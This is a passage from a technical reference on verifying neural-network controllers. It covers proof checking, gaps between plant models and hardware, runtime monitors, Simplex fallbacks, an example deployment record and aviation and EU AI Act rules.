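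In the main track, α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result and 3,164 correct ones, while NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect and 2,637 correct. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 incorrect results. The incorrect counts include missing counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts, but they cannot include false proofs that no tool exposed.

### Proofs that another program checks

A verifier can also produce a proof of its verdict that a much simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes such a proof as a tree. Each branching point is a case split, and each end point lists multipliers that combine the constraints there into an obvious contradiction.

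In the two-neuron example, the change in action D equals 2s when x is between 0.1 and 0.4, and a violation would need D above 0.25. The multiplier for the limit s ≤ 0.1 is 2, which gives D ≤ 0.2 and rules out a violation. The checker only has to do this arithmetic and confirm that the cases cover everything, so it would catch a tool that skipped part of the range, as one did in the aircraft stability proof mentioned earlier.

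These proofs can be very large because the verifier records many intermediate facts that it never uses. Isac and colleagues remove the unused ones. Their best method made proofs 37 to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88%, but verification took 7 to 20% longer. It may be impossible to keep every proof short. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), a general method for producing short proofs would resolve a major open problem in complexity theory.

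The checker must be reliable too. Cordeiro and colleagues report that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, while a separate checker written in the Imandra language uses exact arithmetic but is slower. In *TorchLean* (2026), outside solvers produce certificates and the theorem prover Lean checks them. Another approach is to prove that the verifier itself is correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this for the part of the VeRAPAk tool that divides up the input range, and also proves that this part always finishes. The proof does not cover the interchangeable routines that examine each piece.

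Checked proofs are not yet standard, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal for the competition. Such proofs address only bugs in the verifier. If the checker assumes exact arithmetic, the proven property can still fail when the controller runs on a processor that rounds.

### When the plant differs from its model

A closed-loop proof also depends on the plant's equations. In the noisy loop from the start of this reference, let g be the actuator's true strength relative to the model:

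next x = 1.1x − gk(x + v).

The largest deviation that noise can sustain is then gkε/(1 − |1.1 − gk|).

| Actuator strength g | Largest deviation, k = 0.6 | Largest deviation, k = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (worn) | 1.26ε | 3.2ε |
| 1.00 (as modelled) | 1.20ε | 20ε |
| 1.02 | 1.20ε | 34ε |
| 1.05 | 1.19ε | no bound |

For k = 2.0, an actuator only 5% stronger than modeled removes the guarantee, while a worn one makes the loop safer. A controller that passes tests with an old actuator could therefore fail with a new one. The usual remedy is to prove the property for every g in a range, which adds a variable to the query.

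Friction can be treated as a disturbance. If a sticky joint does not respond to any action smaller than 0.05, the action is wrong by at most 0.05 at each step. This error increases the largest deviation by at most 0.1 for k = 0.6 and at most 0.5 for k = 2.0.

The behavior of other agents is harder to bound. The safe braking distance for the highway car covers any braking by the car in front up to a stated limit, but the single-lane model does not include cars cutting in from the side. On a shared network path, competing senders react to the controller, so their traffic is not a fixed disturbance.

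Hardware tests have exposed gaps between the verified model and the deployed system. *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) verified controllers that steered a small car from lidar readings. In surroundings similar to the model, verification was a good guide to which controllers drove safely. In other surroundings, the lidar produced faulty readings that the model did not include, and cars crashed. The proofs could handle about 40 laser rays, while a typical scan has 1,081.

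*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a similar experience with a robot arm for capturing space debris. The engineers wrote 20 requirements, including some on collisions and grip force, and checked the system by static verification and runtime monitoring. Some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware. In both cases, the hardware differed from the model, and only a physical test revealed the difference. Neither case shows an error in the verification method.

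### When the controller changes

Retraining voids a proof about the network, as the checks of the streaming controller Pensieve showed. Less obvious changes can also void it. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers usually check a file in the ONNX exchange format and that no one verifies the conversion to it. The software that runs the network may also merge layers for speed. It is safest to verify the exported file after all conversions, deploy that same file, and turn off optimisations that change the calculation.

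A well-structured proof limits the work after retraining. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, split it into two claims:

1. The network satisfies a property ψ.
2. With any network that satisfies ψ, the whole system is safe.

Retraining affects only the first claim. Teuber and colleagues divided the work the same way but combined the two results by hand. The new method exports ψ from one specification to both the network verifier and the theorem prover, so the two cannot use different versions without anyone noticing.

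Deployment can change the system even if the weights stay fixed, because a new controller leads the plant into different states. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) analyses this for networks trained on recorded data. In the simplest case, a constant action error δ shifts the state by δ/(1 − φ), where φ is the factor by which the loop multiplies a deviation at each step. An error of 0.1 shifts the state by 0.2 if φ is 0.5 and by 1.0 if φ is 0.9, possibly into a region with little training data.

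A worst-case proof still holds after such a shift if its range includes the new states. But the share of readings inside that range may differ from the share in the old controller's logs, and a noise bound estimated from those logs may be too small. The confidence level of a conformal bound also no longer applies, because the new errors are not exchangeable with the old ones.

Even a plant model that fits the logged data perfectly can be wrong. Suppose an old controller always used u = −0.6x, and the logs show that x halves at every step. Both next x = 1.1x + u and next x = 1.4x + 1.5u fit these data perfectly. A new controller with u = −2x is stable in the first model, with a factor of −0.9, but unstable in the second, with a factor of −1.6. To tell the models apart, the engineer has to vary the action independently of the state while collecting data. Lippi also points out that the old controller's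 actions in such data are correlated with unmeasured disturbances, so the network partly learns the disturbances instead of the plant.

Lippi's remedy is to keep training the network slowly during operation, with a conventional controller as a stabilising backup. In a simulated oscillator, this kept the trajectory close to the target, while with a frozen network it drifted away. But a network that changes at every step has no fixed weights to verify. The engineer has to either prove safety for every permitted change of weights, which is much harder, or check each action as it happens.

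### How much can a proof guarantee about the physical world?

These gaps are central to a wider dispute about AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems should provide quantitative safety guarantees. Its approach combines a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate.

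The argument for certificates is that tests cover only the cases someone tried, and a capable system may meet or create situations nobody thought of. A certificate also lets outsiders check the reasoning without trusting the developer or the AI that wrote the proof. Proofs are also becoming less work to write. For example, Murray developed the machine-checked proofs for the rounding method with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and audited the definitions, assumptions and main theorem statements.

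Critics also see the difficulty in that audit. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about symbols, so for physical systems they can guarantee at best the behaviour of an approximate model. Nobody has equations for how a general AI's advice affects the people who read it, or a formula that separates harmful effects from acceptable ones. Better theorem proving does not supply either. A proof based on a wrong world model could do harm if it persuades people to drop other precautions.

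Both sides are partly right, but the objection is much weaker for narrow controllers. The crosswind proof by Daggitt and colleagues covers unlimited time and depends on a few lines of equations and two measurable limits, one on the wind and one on the sensor error. If the wind can change by 1.2 per step instead of 1, the bound on the car's position rises from 3 metres to 3.2, and the car could leave the road. An engineer can check for this by measuring the wind, but no comparable measurement would validate a model of everything a general AI might affect.

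A narrow task does not guarantee a good model or a good specification, though. Aurora sets only a sending rate, but its plant is the internet, which is hard to model. Several of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks provably satisfied sensible rules about individual advisories, but the system could still steer an aircraft into a collision. The case for proof is strongest where the physics is simple, the unsafe states are easy to define and the engineer can check every assumption by measurement, as with a car's braking distance or a satellite's rotation.

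## Deciding whether to deploy

Before deployment, a reviewer has to judge whether the proofs and tests apply to the system that will run. Reviewers have rarely taken part in the work, so they depend on a written record.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

The record should begin with the exact network file and its hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. If the file on the device has a different hash, the proof applies to a different network.

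The property should be stated in physical units. The operating range should come with a reason for its limits and the share of logged readings that fall inside it. The noise bound should come with the recorded errors it is based on, including which sensors produced them and at what temperatures. It also helps to know when each limit last changed and whether the change came just after a counterexample.

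To assess the verification, the reviewer needs to know the tool, its version and settings, and the verdict on every query, because "no violations found" is also true if every query timed out. The record should also state whether a second program checked the proofs. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives weight to such checks, saying that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs.

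The report of any hardware tests should list the units tested, the test conditions and how close each run came to the limits. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise, is the usual measure of software testing, but it is useless here. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

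EASA suggests similar questions for aviation authorities, including what the system should not be used for and whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) offers a framework for turning such evidence into a structured safety argument. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding.

### An example record

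The record below is an example with an invented platform, file and measurements. A motor keeps a camera platform level. Ten times a second, the policy reads the measured tilt y in degrees and returns a correction u, which the motor driver clips to between −1 and 1. The plant model, from the start of this reference, is next x = 1.1x + u, where x is the true tilt.

| Item | Entry | Does it block deployment? |
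|---|---|---|
| Network | `level_v7.onnx`, 321 parameters, ReLU, 32-bit, hash on file | No |
| Deployed file | An 8-bit conversion of the network above | Yes |
| Requirement | From any tilt within 4°, the tilt never exceeds 4° | No |
| Noise bound | 0.1°; the largest of 20,000 recorded errors was 0.07°, all at 15 to 25 °C | Only for outdoor use |
| Property | For readings from −4.1° to 4.1°, 1.1y + u stays between −3.89° and 3.89° | No |
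| Plant model | Assumes a motor strength of 1.00; three motors measured 0.96 to 1.05 | Yes |
| Tools | α,β-CROWN and Marabou, with versions and settings; same verdicts | No |
| Result | Proved for readings from −3.5° to 3.5°, unknown beyond | Not if a fallback acts there |
| Fallback | Full correction towards level beyond 3.5°; policy resumes below 3.0° | No |
| Hardware tests | 200 runs on two units; no reading above 2.9° | Yes |

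The property is derived from the requirement that the tilt stay within 4°. The next tilt differs from 1.1y + u by at most 1.1 × 0.1° = 0.11°, so keeping that sum within 3.89° is enough to meet the requirement.

The controller can't be deployed anywhere until the engineer resolves three entries. The proof covers the 32-bit network, so the engineer has to deploy that network or verify the 8-bit one. A motor 5% stronger than modelled can change the tilt by an extra 0.05° per step, so the verifier has to prove the property again with a limit of 3.84°. No hardware test run came near 3.5°, so nobody has seen the fallback take over. The engineer should start some runs near the limit and inject false readings in others.

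The temperature gap matters only outdoors, where the sensor may be less accurate. The unknown verdict would block deployment if the policy acted on readings beyond 3.5°, but the fallback handles those readings instead. An unknown verdict is acceptable only when a fallback takes over in this way, and that arrangement needs its own proof.

### Monitors

A monitor is a small program that checks the proof's assumptions while the system runs. The simplest monitor compares each reading with the operating range. In a closed loop, a monitor can also check that the estimated state stays inside the invariant set or the computed reachable set. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* reports that runtime monitors detected faults that the engineers had injected in tests with the space debris arm.

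Another monitor compares each reading with the model's prediction. On the platform, the difference

next y − (1.1y + u)

can be at most 0.1 + 0.11 = 0.21° if the model and the noise bound are right. A larger value means that at least one of them is wrong.

A small value proves much less. If the sensor has a constant error b, the difference is only −0.1b, so an error of 2.1°, or 21 times the noise bound, sets off no alarm. The alarm also misses most random errors that exceed the bound. If errors are independent and normally distributed and the bound is 3σ, an error exceeds it about every 37 seconds, but the alarm goes off only about every 74 minutes. A second, independent sensor detects bias more reliably.

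Monitoring also shows how much of the controller's operation a proof covers. For the congestion controller Aurora, the proofs at 70% coverage probably exclude healthy, idle connections. A monitor that enforced the proven range could hand control to the fallback on many ordinary connections, and users would then get little benefit from the learned policy.

### Simplex and shielding

In the Simplex arrangement, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs until a monitor hands control to a simpler, verified one. The complex controller does not need to be verified, because safety depends on the handover and the simpler controller.

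A shield checks each action before the plant receives it and replaces only the unsafe ones. If the platform's reading is 3.0°, the inequality from the record requires 3.3 + u ≤ 3.89, so a shield that applies it blocks only corrections above 0.59. A proof of the property for readings up to 3.5° therefore also shows that the shield would not intervene in that range.

Shields are harder to build for systems with many state variables, because an action can be harmless now but lead to a state where no action is safe. The designer therefore needs an invariant set or a control envelope, such as the one Prebet and colleagues proved for the highway car.

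Choosing a fallback can also be difficult. Cubic, an older congestion controller, would be a natural fallback for Aurora, but in the *Contracts* experiments small delay jitter caused Cubic to starve a competing flow. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* also describes a drone that inspects an underground mine. After a failure such as signal loss, its fallback is to retrace its path and land. The drone has to do this without GPS and without hitting the walls, so the fallback needs as much checking as the normal controller.

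### Verifying the switch

An engineer can verify the platform's switch in two steps:

1. The fallback keeps every tilt within 4° inside that limit. At 4°, full correction gives 1.1 · 4 − 1 = 3.4°.
2. The last decision before a handover never takes the tilt past 4°.

With an unverified policy, the second step has to allow for the worst action. From a tilt x, the next tilt can be as large as 1.1x + 1, so the policy may act only while x is at most 2.72°. The reading can be 0.1° too low, so the handover must happen at a reading of 2.62°. The proof in the record rules out harmful actions up to a reading of 3.5°, so the policy can keep control until then.

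If the engineer sets the threshold for the unverified policy at 2.72° without allowing for noise, a tilt of 2.82° can read as 2.72°, and the policy can push the platform to 4.1°. The correct threshold prevents these late handovers but causes some unnecessary ones, because a tilt from 2.52° to 2.72° may trigger a handover even though the policy could safely have acted once more.

Noise can also make the system switch back and forth between the two controllers. To prevent this, the record specifies that control returns only when the measured tilt is below 3.0°. Two readings of an unchanged tilt differ by at most 0.2°, so noise alone cannot move the reading across the 0.5° gap between the two thresholds.

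The false jump in the InnoCube satellite's wheel speed reading would have caused a false handover if a monitor had treated a single jump of that size as a fault. A monitor that required two abnormal readings in a row would ignore an isolated glitch, but it would delay every handover by one step. On the platform, the unverified policy could then act twice before the fallback took over, so the threshold would have to fall from 2.62° to 1.47°.

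Late handovers are the bigger danger for the highway car. The monitor that prevented all its crashes in simulation used exact readings. In the earlier example of two cars at 30 metres per second, the safe gap is 30 metres if the monitor runs once a second. If the front car's speed reading is 1 metre per second too high, the monitor allows a gap of only 23.9 metres. If the front car then brakes fully, the controlled car hits it about 5.3 seconds later at a relative speed of 5 metres per second. The monitor therefore needs the same noise margin as the proof.

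### When to repeat the checks

A change to the network, the plant or the conditions can invalidate a proof, so the record should list in advance the checks that each kind of change requires.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, quantisation or file conversion | All network checks, and closed-loop proofs that used the old network |
| New processor or software library | The rounding bound and the hardware tests |
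| New sensor, or logged errors above the bound | The noise bound and everything that relies on it, including the switch |
| New motor, or wear beyond the measured range | The plant model, closed-loop proofs and fallback proof |
| More frequent handovers than before | A search for the cause, then whichever checks it affects |
| Soundness bug in the verifier | Every query that the faulty version proved |

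Aviation guidance has a similar rule. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under EASA's concept papers, an earlier certification does not automatically carry over when the hardware or software that runs the network changes. The change requires an impact analysis to determine what the applicant must reassess.

### Aviation rules and guidance

EASA's rules for AI are still proposals. In November 2025, it published a first set of specifications, NPA 2025-07, in response to the high-risk requirements of the EU AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. The proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. A second proposal will adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation.

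EASA's guidance goes further than the proposed rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. The concept papers are not binding by themselves, but EASA uses them to set special conditions that applicants must meet in individual certification projects.

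A reinforcement-learning policy currently has no clear route to approval in a critical flight function. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and none at assurance levels A or B, which cover the most serious failures. Imitation learning on recorded decisions could meet the training requirement, but a network that directly controls an airliner's flight surfaces would normally be excluded because it would fall under level A or B.

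The planned industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has similar limits. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first release in mid-2026 and said it would cover only levels C and D. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the European working group behind the standard, still lists it as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026. The group's report on how the standard falls short for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. The standard will be guidance, but regulators can accept it as a way to comply with binding rules, as they did with the existing standard for aircraft software.

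The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on what evidence would be enough for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes, a level D function where the pilot makes the decision. The FAA also expects applicants to set requirements for a network's sensitivity, meaning how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. A robustness proof gives a worst-case limit on that change. Such a proof may suit the FAA particularly well because the agency has criticised the draft standard for focusing on the development process instead of the deployed network.

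EASA has also tested formal methods as evidence. In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and Collins used them to check the stability and robustness of a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. The network supports maintenance on the ground, so the project did not test a closed loop.

### Cars and industrial plants

In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues review the standards relevant to the laboratory's accelerators and cooling systems. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Both recommend formal methods for high-risk systems, but compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

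Fink and colleagues also describe how the standards divide the work. A safety engineer sets the high-level requirement, a control engineer turns it into a concrete specification, and a formal methods expert translates the specification into a query. If the check succeeds, the next step is "Deploy and Monitor". Otherwise, they refine the specification and try again. The reviewer should look closely at these refinements, since they could remove the cases that failed.

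IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry, does not cover neural networks in safety instrumented systems, the separate systems that bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. Engineers therefore have no established way to justify using a neural network in such a system, although the standard does not ban it. A more practical design uses the network for normal control and a conventional safety system as the fallback. This resembles Simplex, and the safety system's thresholds need the same allowance for noise and delay.

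### The EU AI Act and network controllers

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For machinery, the requirements will instead come mainly through the Machinery Regulation, under further rules that the European Commission must adopt in time to apply from 2 August 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

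Once the duties apply, Article 15 will require high-risk systems to be robust against errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this, so a verified fallback would be relevant evidence. The Article does not require a formal proof.

Most network controllers will probably not count as high-risk. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat a system as high-risk only if it is a safety component, it helps to run critical digital infrastructure or another listed service, and its operator is an officially designated critical entity. A safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. The draft excludes network optimisation and load prediction from the high-risk category but includes a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

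On that reading, Aurora, the streaming controller Pensieve and the wireless controller CMARS all fall outside the category. Even a CMARS policy that left an emergency service without enough capacity would probably fall outside it, because the policy does not protect the equipment from physical harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Operators of such controllers should therefore expect to set their own conditions for deployment, including what the record must contain and who can refuse approval.
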